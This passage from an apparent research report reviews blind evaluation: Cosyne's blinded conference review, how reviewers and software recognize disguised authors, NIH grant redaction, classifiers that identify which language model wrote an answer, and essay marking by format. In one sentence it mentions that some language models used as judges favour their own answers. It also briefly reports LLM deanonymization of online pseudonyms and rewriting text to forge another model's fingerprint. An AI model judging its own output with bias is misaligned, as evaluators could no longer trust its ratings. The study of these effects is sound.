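Choosing papers by blind scores could still modestly lower their quality. Uchida could rule out only a loss of more than about five citations per accepted paper. That is just a tenth of a standard deviation, because a few papers attract a great many citations, but it is about a fifth of the average of 26.

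Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Acceptance by the conference might itself attract citations, which would make reviewers who influenced the decision look perceptive. Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cut-off and found no significant evidence that acceptance had this effect. Researchers may also cite famous colleagues more than their work deserves. If so, reviewers who could see the names and rewarded fame would predict citations better without judging quality better, and blind scores would measure quality better than their equal performance suggests.

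Some blind reviewers could have found out who the authors were, but most of the guesses they volunteered were wrong. Leaving out the reviews with correct guesses did not remove the effects of blinding.

### Four causes of a score gap

Uchida distinguishes four possible reasons why reviewers who can see names score two submissions differently when they have the same content but different authors. The first two are accurate and inaccurate statistical discrimination. Third, reviewers may be pursuing another objective, such as choosing lively speakers or helping the people who would benefit most from attending. The fourth category covers all other causes, including taste-based discrimination.

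To separate these causes, Uchida assumes that a reviewer's score depends on beliefs in roughly this way:

score = constant + b × expected quality + c × expected other benefits + remainder

Uchida measures a submission's content by its blind scores, because blind reviewers did not see who wrote it. The second blind reviewer's score is used to correct for noise in the first. Uchida then uses citations and publications to measure how good each group's work turned out to be, given its content. To learn what reviewers believed, Uchida returned to the conference in 2024 and asked reviewers who could see names to predict these outcomes and to rate how engaging the talk would be and how much the author and the conference would benefit. Comparing their predictions with the scores they gave yields b and c. Multiplying these weights by the differences between groups gives the number of points each cause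 contributes, and the points left over are the remainder.

These are the contributions to each gap, in points on the 10-point scale. A negative number means that it lowered the scores of students or of applicants from lower-ranked institutions:

| Contribution | Students compared with senior applicants | Lower-ranked compared with top-20 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
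| Accurate statistical discrimination | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other objectives | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remainder | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total gap | −0.45 | −0.73 |

Other objectives account for most of the student gap that content does not explain. Reviewers expected students to give less engaging talks. Uchida did not measure how engaging the talks were, so they may have been right. Mistaken beliefs about quality also seem to have contributed. Reviewers predicted that students' work would receive about five fewer citations than comparable work by senior applicants, but the actual difference was about half a citation. The estimates of that difference and of the total contribution of mistaken beliefs are too imprecise to be certain about.

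More than two-thirds of the institution gap, by contrast, comes from content, meaning that blind reviewers also preferred the work from top institutions. The rest is consistent with a liking for prestigious institutions, but it is only 0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.18, so it may be zero. Uchida's own summary for economists, VoxEU's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), presents these explanations more firmly than the paper's estimates support.

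Submissions from lower-ranked institutions later received about 12 fewer citations than those from top institutions, but only about two fewer when the content scores were the same. An institution's rank did indicate quality, but reviewers could find nearly all of that information in the two-page summary, so they lost little when the rank was hidden.

The decomposition relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that blind scores capture everything in a submission that matters to reviewers' beliefs. It also compares predictions that reviewers made in 2024 with the outcomes of papers submitted in 2019, so it assumes that reviewers' beliefs about students and institutions had not changed much in between.

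### How much noise leaves for blinding to fix

At Cosyne, the scores of two reviewers who saw the same paper correlated at only 0.26 when names were shown and 0.23 when they were hidden. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about two points. Replacing one pair of reviewers with another would therefore typically change a paper's average score by about 1.7 points, whereas hiding a senior applicant's name changed it by 0.34.

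If Cosyne had used only blind scores, it would have rejected 30% of the papers it would have accepted with names visible. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points come from the luck of which reviewers a paper gets. The change in the gap between students and senior applicants would have moved only about 18 of the roughly 400 places to students.

For an individual author, then, the choice of reviewers usually matters more than whether they can see the name, but for a group, the name can matter more. Noise helps some students and hurts others, while a bias against students pushes all their scores down. Adding reviewers reduces only the noise, and blinding reduces only the shared bias, so an organization that wants fairer and more accurate decisions may need to do both.

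In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) surveys 52 published experiments on peer review and concludes that interventions often change how reviewers and authors behave but have little effect on reviewers' core judgments, which depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Two earlier results are consistent with this conclusion: blinding changed who received a place at Cosyne in only a small number of cases, and at the 2018 conference, a model without differences between the two systems predicted ratings about as well as one with them.

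The experiment with Smith and Inoua does not fit the finding of "little effect". Changing one name nearly tripled the share of reviewers who recommended rejection. Boudreau's survey allows for such cases, since it also finds that evaluations can change with the information reviewers notice most. Reviewers can hardly overlook a Nobel laureate's name, but they learn very little from most authors' names. An experiment may also find "little effect" because it was too small. When reviewers disagree as much as they do at these conferences, detecting a bias of a third of a point takes hundreds of papers. Boudreau's survey also leaves out working papers such as Uchida's.

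Boudreau adds that disagreement between reviewers is not necessarily error. A statistician and a biologist may score the same paper differently because each notices something the other is not trained to see. Averaging their scores then does not simply cancel out mistakes, and a journal might learn more by choosing reviewers with complementary expertise than by hiding the author's name.

Some of the noise may be impossible to remove. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac calls the variability between reviewers the biggest surprise of the 2018 experiment. An early abstract of that study, *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, proposes an "informed lottery", in which double-blind reviewers identify the good submissions and the conference draws its talks from them at random. This fits Boudreau's conclusion that peer review is better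 at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The lottery would not make the selection less random, but it would stop the conference from treating small differences in noisy scores as differences in merit.

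## How often evaluators recognize a disguised source

Masking a paper hides its author only from reviewers who cannot work out who wrote it. If some of them can, an experiment compares reviewers who all know the author with reviewers who mostly don't, and it will usually understate what complete blinding would do. The size of the shortfall depends on how many reviewers recognize the author:

share of reviews with a correct guess = share with any guess × share of guesses that are right

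Recognition can look common or rare depending on how it is measured. At one software conference in 2016, 85% of reviewers' guesses about who wrote a paper were right, yet 74% of reviews contained no correct guess, because most reviewers did not guess. Reviewers can also look the paper up online instead of guessing.

### Guesses and searches

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, collected guesses at three double-blind conferences on software engineering and programming languages. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew any of the authors and, if so, to name one and explain what had given the author away. The 2,819 reviews produced these results:

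| Conference | Reviews with a guess | Guesses that were right | Reviews with a correct guess | Papers with at least one correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 14% | 72% | 10% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 30% | 85% | 26% | 50% |
| PLDI | 26% | 74% | 19% | 44% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because every paper had at least three reviewers. The share of reviews matters most for average scores. If reviewers discuss their verdicts, the share of papers also matters, because one reviewer who recognizes an author can tell the others.

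The question was optional, so some reviewers may have recognized an author without saying so. It may also have prompted guesses that nobody would otherwise have made. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than those who called themselves outsiders (19% against 7% at ASE), but for the most part their guesses were not significantly more accurate. Reviewers did worse in Uchida's experiment at Cosyne, where most of the guesses were wrong.

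Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers at two other double-blind conferences, in an anonymous survey, whether they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Of those who replied, 36% said yes at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and 42% said yes at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation.

Only 16% of ICML's reviewers and 51% of EC's answered the survey. If none of the others had searched, the true shares would be 6% and 22%. Rastogi and colleagues think the survey probably undercounted searches, since reviewers who had broken anonymity may have been reluctant to answer. The percentages also count a reviewer who looked up one of several papers the same as one who looked up all of them. A search could succeed only if the paper was online, and about 36% of ICML submissions were on the main preprint server, where researchers post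 papers before publication, by the end of the review period.

### What gives an author away

The topic was the most common clue at ASE, where reviewers mentioned it 75 times. They also mentioned an obvious reference to the authors' earlier work, data or code (31 times), having already reviewed the paper or read a draft (21 times), and having seen a talk (three times). At the other two conferences, reviewers said the citations had revealed the authors in about two-fifths of the reviews that included a guess.

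Boudreau describes a 1990 trial at a medical journal in which 27% of the blinded reviewers identified the authors, mostly because the authors had cited themselves, the reviewer knew their previous work, or the editors had missed a name in the manuscript. According to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, scientists applying for grants work in such narrow areas that their preliminary data and study designs can identify them.

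Preprints expose some authors more than others. For ICML papers already online, 11% of reviewers had already seen the paper if one of its authors worked at a top-ranked institution, compared with 7% for the rest. Researchers at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post their papers early.

An editor can remove some of these clues. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted three or more guesses each and accounted for 40% of all guesses, so masking a few papers better would have prevented many guesses. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require authors to change the title and reword the abstract during review, which would make the online version harder to find. But rewording can't hide a paper's topic or method, because these are part of its content. Orchestral auditions largely avoid this problem because candidates play short set excerpts.

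### Redacting 1,200 grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a large test of removing identifying information from grant applications. A 2011 study had found that Black scientists were only 55% as likely as white scientists to win NIH funding. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 real applications that NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists. Another 400 came from white scientists and were matched to the first group on original score and seven other characteristics, such as field and career stage. The remaining 400 were a random sample of white scientists' applications.

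A contractor's staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details, which took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours of checking. Six new reviewers then scored each application, three using the original and three using the redacted version. No funding depended on the result.

Reviewers of redacted applications guessed the applicant or research group in 28% of reviews, and 78% of those guesses were right. They correctly identified the applicant or group in 21.6% of all reviews. The rate of correct identification was 19% for Black applicants and 27% for a random sample of white applicants.

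It is harder to tell how well reviewers recognized race. In redacted reviews, they guessed that white applicants were white 87% of the time, but they also guessed that Black applicants were white 61% of the time, so "white" was largely a default answer. They identified Black applicants as Black 28% of the time, down from 58% with the original applications. Since they guessed that white applicants were Black only 2% of the time, some clues to race must have survived the redaction.

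Average scores were as follows, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst:

| Applicants | Original application | Redacted application |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction halved the score gap between Black and matched white applicants, from 0.24 points to 0.12, and more than halved the gap between Black applicants and the random sample. It worsened white applicants' scores and left Black applicants' scores almost unchanged. Similarly, hiding names at Cosyne lowered senior applicants' scores without raising students' scores.

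The evidence for this effect is only moderate. The main test planned in advance by Nakamura and colleagues, which used the matched applications, gave a p-value of 0.17, but a secondary test with the random sample was statistically significant. The gap between the matched groups was surprising because NIH's own reviewers had given both groups the same average score. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to regression to the mean. To match the Black applicants, they had to choose white applicants with below-average scores, some of whom had probably been unlucky with their first reviewers and did better the second time.

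Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores of redacted applications from white scientists. Reviewers may have been giving established scientists credit for their reputations, which they could no longer do after redaction. Or redaction may have made the applications themselves worse, because the scientists had written them for readers who would know who they were. A leading user of a technique, for example, might leave out the details and rely on their name to show that they can carry it out. If the second explanation is right, redaction would have little lasting effect, because applicants would learn to include the details.

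The same ambiguity would affect a trial of neutralized model answers. Removing bold type from a finished answer may make it harder to follow if the model has learned to mark its main point that way. A model that had learned to write for plain text would have made the point clear in words.

### The arithmetic of imperfect blinding

Suppose that seeing authors' names creates a gap of 0.5 points between two groups of authors, and that 30% of blind reviewers recognize the author anyway. These reviewers still produce the full gap, and the other 70% produce none, so the average gap under blind review is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. An experiment that compares the two kinds of review would find that blinding reduced the gap by 0.35 points, which is 70% of the true effect of the names. In general,

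true effect = measured effect ÷ (1 − recognition rate)

The correction is modest at the recognition rates in the software conferences and the NIH trial. If evaluators recognize 20% of sources, the true effect is 1.25 times the measured one. At the 46% that Blank found among economists, it is 1.85 times.

The formula assumes that reviewers who recognize an author react as they would to a printed name, that the others react as if they had no idea who wrote the paper, and that reviewers recognize both groups of authors equally often. The last assumption fails for famous authors. Boudreau reports that the economists in Blank's study identified well-known authors correctly particularly often.

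Suppose that blind reviewers recognize 50% of famous authors and 10% of unknown ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 30%. If the whole gap comes from a half-point bonus for famous authors, half of the bonus remains under blind review, so the measured effect is 0.25 points. Correcting for the average rate, by dividing by 0.7, gives 0.36, which is too low. If the gap instead comes from a half-point penalty for unknown authors, only 0.05 points remain, the measured effect is 0.45, and the same correction gives 0.64, which is too high. The correction should use the recognition rate for the authors whose scores change when their names are shown. In most of the peer-review experiments, hiding names lowered the scores of the favoured group, so the rate for famous authors matters more than the average.

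The assumption about how reviewers react can fail too, because someone who recognizes the author on the last page may already have made up their mind. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) analyses a theoretical computer science conference that revealed the authors' names after reviewers had submitted their first reviews, then let them make changes. Reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1% of the reviews. Some may have kept their scores to avoid the appearance of favouritism, but a name revealed late probably influences reviewers less than one on the title page.

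Researchers sometimes check for this problem by excluding reviewers who recognized the author. Boudreau describes a 1998 trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which all reviewers received the same paper. The odds that a blinded reviewer recommended rejection were about half those for a reviewer who saw the names. Of the 90 blinded reviewers, 23 correctly named the authors. Excluding them lowered the odds ratio from about 0.5 to about 0.3, so blinding appeared to have a stronger effect. The ratio was expected to fall, but it fell a little more than expected. If the 23 had behaved just like reviewers who saw the names, including them should have raised the ratio from 0.3 to only about 0.4 or 0.45.

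In the NIH trial, by contrast, excluding reviews in which the reviewer had identified the applicant barely changed the results. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts that the reduction in the gap between the matched groups would grow only from 0.12 points to 0.15 at a recognition rate of about 19%. That difference of 0.03 is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.29.

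Dropping the reviewers who recognized an author also undermines the random assignment, because they tend to know the field well and the papers they recognize tend to come from prominent groups. The remaining reviews therefore differ from those in the comparison group in both who wrote them and which papers they cover. Keeping every reviewer and dividing the estimated effect by the share who did not recognize the author avoids this problem but depends on the assumptions above.

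### What wrong guesses do

A reviewer who mistakes an unknown author for a famous scientist may score the paper higher because of that scientist's reputation. If wrong attributions are equally common for both groups of authors, they make scores noisier without restoring the gap between the groups. If reviewers mostly guess famous names, because those are the names they can think of, the mistakes can narrow the gap. In the example with a 0.5-point bonus and 30% recognition, suppose that 10% of reviewers take an unknown author for a famous one. Unknown authors then gain 0.05 points on average, and the gap under blind review shrinks from 0.15 points to 0.10. This makes blinding look more effective than it would without the mistakes, although wrong guesses have inflated some of the scores.

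PLDI accepted 7% of the papers whose authorship no reviewer tried to guess, 22% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. If reviewers were favoring the people they had in mind, a wrong guess helped a paper about as much as a correct one. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may instead have been more likely to link a paper to a known researcher when they thought it was good. At ASE, acceptance rates hardly differed between the three groups.

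In the NIH results, redaction greatly increased the share of reviewers who thought a Black applicant was white, but Black applicants' scores did not improve. Reviewers may have cared more about an applicant's reputation than about race, and mistaking a Black applicant for white would not have given that applicant a reputation.

Wrong guesses can also affect how freely reviewers criticize. Committee members at the software conferences sometimes said they had been sure a fellow member had written a paper, but later learned they were wrong. A reviewer who makes this mistake might soften a review needlessly.

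### Software that names the author

Software can now recognize authors whom most human reviewers would not. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) reports that a system trained on papers by 2,070 prolific authors correctly attributed 73% of the papers it had not seen before. Random guessing would almost never succeed with so many candidates. The system used the text and the names of the authors cited. With only the cited names, it was right 54% of the time, and still 43% when self-citations were left out.

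The dataset held about 100 papers by each of the 2,070 candidates, and the true author was always among them. With 25 papers per author, the system's accuracy fell to 57%. A student submitting a first paper would be much harder to identify, so masking again protects the best-known researchers least.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to pick its author from five researchers who worked on similar topics. The better of two openly available models, both well behind the current ones, was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Its accuracy rose to 69% when the other four candidates came from a broad range of fields, so it relied heavily on the topic.

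Gloire and Mitra also gave the task to 20 graduate researchers, who judged 100 papers in total and were right only 11% of the time. That is worse than chance, which suggests that something misled them. The result is therefore a poor measure of what an experienced reviewer could do, and comparing the models with chance is a safer guide to their ability than the models' nearly fourfold advantage over people.

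Language models also make searching easier. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent with internet access could identify the people behind pseudonymous online profiles and conversations with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. A reviewer unwilling to spend hours searching for an author might still ask a chatbot.

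### Recognizing a model by its answers

Language models also have habits that identify them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from different companies and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to identify which model wrote an answer. It was correct for 97% of new answers. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude often began with phrases such as "according to the text".

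Formatting accounts for part of this. When Sun and colleagues replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only headings, lists, bold type and similar elements, a classifier still identified the model correctly 73% of the time. But in a separate test with four smaller models, asking them to write in plain text lowered accuracy only from 96% to 91%, so removing the formatting does not make the models anonymous.

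Rewriting the answers is closer to neutralization. Sun and colleagues had another language model paraphrase, translate or summarize the answers, then trained new classifiers on the results. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar test with models from eight families. They also combined paraphrasing with a harsher treatment that cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed all formatting, punctuation and capital letters. The classifiers named the right model this often:

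| Version of the answer | Sun and colleagues (chance 20%) | Modarres and colleagues (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 81% |
| Paraphrased | 91% | 72% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | not tested | 56% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92% | not tested |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58% | not tested |

Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier and far fewer answers, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Another classifier might therefore exceed their 56% on heavily rewritten text.

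Disguising the answers hid their layout better than their word choice. The accuracy of a classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting fell from 52% on the original answers to 23% on the paraphrased and stripped ones, while the accuracy of one that used words and short strings of letters fell from 80% to 54%. Models' answers also differ in content, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. In Sun and colleagues' tests, only summarizing made the models much harder to tell apart, and a summary leaves things out. A developer who wanted to make the source unrecognizable would probably have to make the answer less faithful to the original.

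Neither experiment rewrote the answers into one prescribed style, which might hide the source better than an ordinary paraphrase. Rewriting can also make a text appear to come from a different source. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites one model's text so that classifiers usually attribute it to another model the forger has chosen.

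Closely related models are harder to distinguish. Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell two successive versions of a Llama model apart only 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one model had produced with different settings for choosing words, and never exceeded 60% accuracy. Many training datasets pair two answers from the same model, so a rater has no rival source to recognize, although one answer may still be more polished than the other.

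### How well people recognize machine text

Classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what a human rater would notice. The best evidence on people comes from a different task, in which Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked participants whether a human or an AI had written each article. Half the articles were by AI. Four participants who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

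Five people who often used language models for writing did far better. Their majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles. They remained accurate even when the AI text was paraphrased or the AI was told to write more like a human. They noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Russell and colleagues had found one very accurate reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the result reflects the ability of experienced readers rather than typical raters.

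One result on telling AI from human writing also bears on the separate task of telling one model from another. A reader who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary did well with text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But when the AI articles came from Claude, which this reader had never used, the reader missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. This suggests that some of what experienced readers learn is specific to the models they know. Regular visitors to Arena have a good chance to learn models' habits, because the site reveals their names after every vote.

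### When recognition matters for a rater

A rater who does not care which company wins and has no opinion about which model is better would vote the same way whether or not they recognized the source. For this rater, neutralization can succeed even if a classifier can still trace the answer to its model, as long as the remaining traces do not change the vote. For example, an unusual preference for the word "overall" may identify a model without making anyone like its answers more.

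Recognizing the model matters if the rater has expectations about it. A rater who believes a model is good at mathematics may trust its proof without checking it. Even if the belief is accurate, the vote then reflects the model's reputation and adds little information about the answer.

Like other imperfect blinding, neutralizing the style of model answers can reduce bias about their source even if raters still sometimes recognize it. This reduction is a side effect of removing presentation cues. In an invented example, a rater choosing between a favourite model and an equally good rival prefers the favourite's answer 60% of the time when recognizing it and 50% of the time otherwise. If the rater recognizes the favourite in 40% of comparisons, the favourite wins 54% of them. If neutralization lowers recognition to 15%, the favourite wins 51.5%.

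Some raters do have a stake in the outcome. A company's employees or admirers could use a classifier to find its answers on a public ranking site and vote for them. The results after paraphrasing suggest that neutralization would make this harder but not prevent it. Language models used as judges raise a similar concern, since some favour their own answers.

A reward model can also learn to respond to the source even if no rater recognized it. If one model's answers in the training data are usually more accurate and share a characteristic vocabulary, the reward model may learn to give that vocabulary higher scores, even though the raters judged every answer fairly.

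## Human work judged with its presentation removed

Exam researchers have done to essays roughly what output neutralization would do to model answers. They changed the appearance of finished essays while keeping the words, then asked markers to score them again. In most of these experiments, the plainer version got lower marks.

### Retyping handwritten essays

In the early 1990s the Educational Testing Service in the United States was preparing to offer a test for prospective teachers both on computer and on paper. Its researchers expected typed essays to score higher, since earlier studies had shown that markers reward neat handwriting. In *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?*, Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) tested this with essays from 32 people, who had each written one by hand and another on a computer. Typists copied the handwritten essays,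 transcribers wrote out the typed ones by hand, and readers who did not know the study's purpose scored all the versions.

Essays scored higher on average when handwritten than when typed. According to Education Week (1994), scores fell significantly when typists converted handwritten essays and rose slightly when transcribers copied typed ones by hand. Because the readers scored the same essays in both formats, differences in what the candidates wrote cannot explain the result.

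Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, repeated the comparison with 172 essays that pupils near Boston had written by hand. Two markers, nearly always teachers, scored each version for its ideas and its English, which gave a total between 4 and 20. No marker saw the same essay twice. These were the average totals:

| School grade | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced in larger type |
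|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Single-spaced typing lowered an essay's score by between 1.4 and 2.2 points. Earlier researchers had suspected that typed essays score lower because they look shorter, but double spacing, which makes them look longer, did not reliably raise scores.

Most later studies found a similar effect. *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* (Lestari, 2024) lists seven studies in which markers gave handwritten versions higher scores and two that found no meaningful difference. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores* (Powers and Farnum, 1997) again found a slight advantage for handwriting, but no difference between essays read on screen and on paper.

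### Why plain type lowered the scores

None of Russell and Tao's markers initially thought they had applied different standards to the two formats. Once they learned about the effect, they suggested several reasons. Most had noticed more mistakes in the typed essays. Their own pupils usually wrote drafts by hand and typed the final version, so the markers expected typed work to be finished. Some felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see, and one took crossings-out as a sign of effort.

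These interviews are weak evidence on their own, because people who have just heard about a bias can easily think of reasons for it. A separate test supports the explanation about mistakes. Two readers marked every error they noticed in 30 essays, each reading half of them in type and half in handwriting. On average, they marked 8.2 spelling errors per typed essay and 4.7 per handwritten one. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in the typed versions.

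In a follow-up experiment, Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, altered the typed version to see what would restore the lost points. Eight markers scored 60 other eighth-grade essays in four formats:

| Version of the essay | Average total | Essays given the same total by both markers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 15.30 | 47% |
| Plain type | 14.02 | 33% |
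| Plain type, spelling corrected | 14.83 | 50% |
| Font imitating handwriting | 15.75 | 55% |

Typing lowered scores by 1.3 points, and correcting the spelling recovered 0.8 of them. Russell and Tao conclude that spelling explains only a fraction of the effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether spelling explains nearly all of it or nearly none.

The font that imitated handwriting removed the penalty completely, perhaps because it made the essays harder to read. Four of the eight markers complained about the font, and some admitted scoring on a general impression. Yet pairs of markers gave identical totals more often with this font than with plain type, so here too, closer agreement does not necessarily mean better judgment.

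These experiments do not show that the handwritten scores were the right ones. Markers seem to miss about 40% of the misspellings in handwriting that they would notice in type, so their marks for English may have been more accurate when the essay was typed. The fall in the marks for ideas, from 8.85 to 8.03 out of 12, is harder to defend because the ideas had not changed. Some of that fall could still be legitimate if type made confusing passages easier to notice.

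A neutral rewrite that removes a model answer's headings could likewise make a weak argument easier to spot, but it could also lead a rater to mark down a sound answer for looking unfinished. A lower rating after the rewrite would not be enough to tell which had happened.

### Damage done by copying

Copying an essay can also lower its score. In *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993), transcribers copied the essays of 157 pupils, 80 from handwriting into type and 77 from type into handwriting. On a six-point scale, the average score fell by about a quarter of a point in both directions, from 3.50 to 3.27 for essays copied into type and from 4.10 to 3.83 for those copied into handwriting.

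Experts who compared the versions found that transcribers had added about two errors per essay, that copies looked shorter than originals, and that some handwritten copies were untidy. Wolfe and colleagues also describe a 1990 study in which 300 handwritten essays scored 0.3 points lower after being typed. That study made no handwritten copies of typed essays, so much of the drop could have come from the copying.

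Copying mistakes can't explain much of Russell and Tao's result, because they checked each transcription word by word and a further check of 3,524 words found only three errors. Such mistakes also can't explain why the Educational Testing Service's typed essays scored higher when copied out by hand. Type and careless copying probably both lower scores. To separate the two effects, a study needs to copy essays both from handwriting to type and from type to handwriting, or check the copies closely.

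An experiment on neutralization would need a similar precaution. If raters judge rewritten answers less accurately than the originals, the cause could be the plain style or claims that the rewriter blurred. A developer could separate the two by having the same rewriter reword some answers without changing their style, then comparing raters' accuracy on the originals and both kinds of rewrite.

At least one careful study found that typing had the opposite effect. Canz, Hoffmann and Kania (2020), in *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments*, compared scores for 430 handwritten German school essays with scores for typed copies. The typed copies scored about 0.1 scale points higher for both content and style, a small but statistically clear difference. Sweiry (2025), in *Making sense of mode effects*, a review published by England's exams regulator, adds that typing helped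 weaker essays more, but helped less when an essay contained several grammatical errors.

The conflicting results would make sense if typed text has opposing effects. It spares markers the work of deciphering handwriting, which may make them more generous, but it also makes errors easier to see and raises expectations. The net effect would then depend on the essays and the markers. An exam board could not assume from the Boston result that typed text will lower scores elsewhere, and a developer could not predict from either result how raters will respond to plain model answers.

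### Training the markers instead

Exam boards can also train the markers instead of changing the essays. After their first experiment, Farnum and colleagues trained new readers to allow for the different impressions that type and handwriting make, and double-spaced the typed essays. The gap between the formats shrank by only about a quarter.

Russell and Tao gave four markers more thorough training. The markers learned about earlier research, compared essays in both formats, and scored four practice essays in type and handwriting before discussing why their scores differed. Their instructors suggested keeping a mental count of errors and considering what might be influencing a score before awarding it. These markers then gave the 60 essays an average of 15.07 in handwriting and 15.22 in type, so typed essays no longer scored lower. Nearly all of the change came from higher scores for typed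 essays.

The result is promising, but it comes from four people who knew what the researchers hoped to find, and it is too imprecise to rule out a remaining penalty of up to about 0.8 points. If markers had been right to notice more errors in typed essays, training them to give those essays the same scores as handwritten ones may have made some scores less accurate.

In training of this kind, raters of model answers would score the same answer in a polished and a plain version and explain any difference in their scores. This would go well beyond instructing them to disregard formatting. It would avoid the risk of damaging the answers, but raters would have to learn to discount many features at once, while the essay markers had to allow only for type.

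### The same format for everyone

A penalty for typed essays is a serious problem if some candidates type and others write by hand. If every essay is typed and loses 1.3 points, the ranking stays the same. Similarly, neutralizing two answers doesn't change which one is preferred if it hurts both equally. A common format distorts a comparison only if it hurts some entries more than others.

Typing every essay treats pupils the same but puts poor spellers at a greater disadvantage than handwriting does. In an invented example, two pupils have equally good ideas, but one makes 2 spelling errors and the other makes 12. If markers notice all the errors in type but only 57% of them in handwriting, as Russell and Tao's counts suggest, they see about six more errors in the second pupil's essay when both are handwritten and ten more when both are typed.

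Whether it is fair for presentation to affect a grade depends on what the exam is supposed to measure. Wolfe and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which history teachers judged the content of essays with varying numbers of errors. Errors lowered the grades of typed essays but had no systematic effect on those of handwritten ones. Typing the essays therefore let errors influence the grades, even though they were irrelevant to historical knowledge. In a spelling test, the same errors would be part of what is being graded.

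Poor handwriting can also hurt or help a candidate. Sweiry cites experiments in which markers gave better grades to more legible essays, whatever the quality of their content. But in a 2003 study of an English-language test, the least legible scripts scored furthest above their typed versions, apparently because bad handwriting hid mistakes.

The format in which candidates have to work can matter more than the format markers see. In one experiment that Russell and Tao describe, 67% of pupils who were used to writing on computers reached a passing standard when they typed, but only 30% did when they had to write by hand. Pupils who typed slowly did worse on a computer. An exam board that requires everyone to use the same format therefore disadvantages pupils who are less practised in it. A standard application form may similarly favour people whose experience fits its headings, and rewriting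 every model answer as plain paragraphs would favour models whose answers are clear without lists.

A uniform format can still improve judgments. Lestari reports a study in which two markers gave the same score to 64% of handwritten essays and 79% of typed copies, although in Russell and Tao's follow-up, markers gave the same score less often for plain type. Clear presentation may also weaken the influence of reputation. Wolfe and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which markers were more generous to pupils they believed were high achievers, especially if the handwriting was poor. Phelps's model of statistical discrimination predicts this pattern.

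### Musicians on silent video

An audition screen hides the player's movements, which are part of the presentation, as well as the player's identity. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance*, Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) tested how much the visual part matters. Participants saw or heard clips of about six seconds from the three finalists in classical music competitions and tried to pick the winner, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

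People who heard only the sound, or who had both sound and video, did no better than chance at choosing the winner. Those who watched silent video chose the winner about half the time. Professional musicians did no better with sound than novices, although most participants in both groups considered sound the most important basis for judging a performance.

The experiment measured how well people could predict the verdicts of competition juries that had watched the musicians play. Silent video would reveal the winner if a jury rewarded expressive movement that had nothing to do with the music. It would also do so if better musicians tend to move with more assurance, in which case movement is a useful clue to quality. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that juries judge mainly by what they see.

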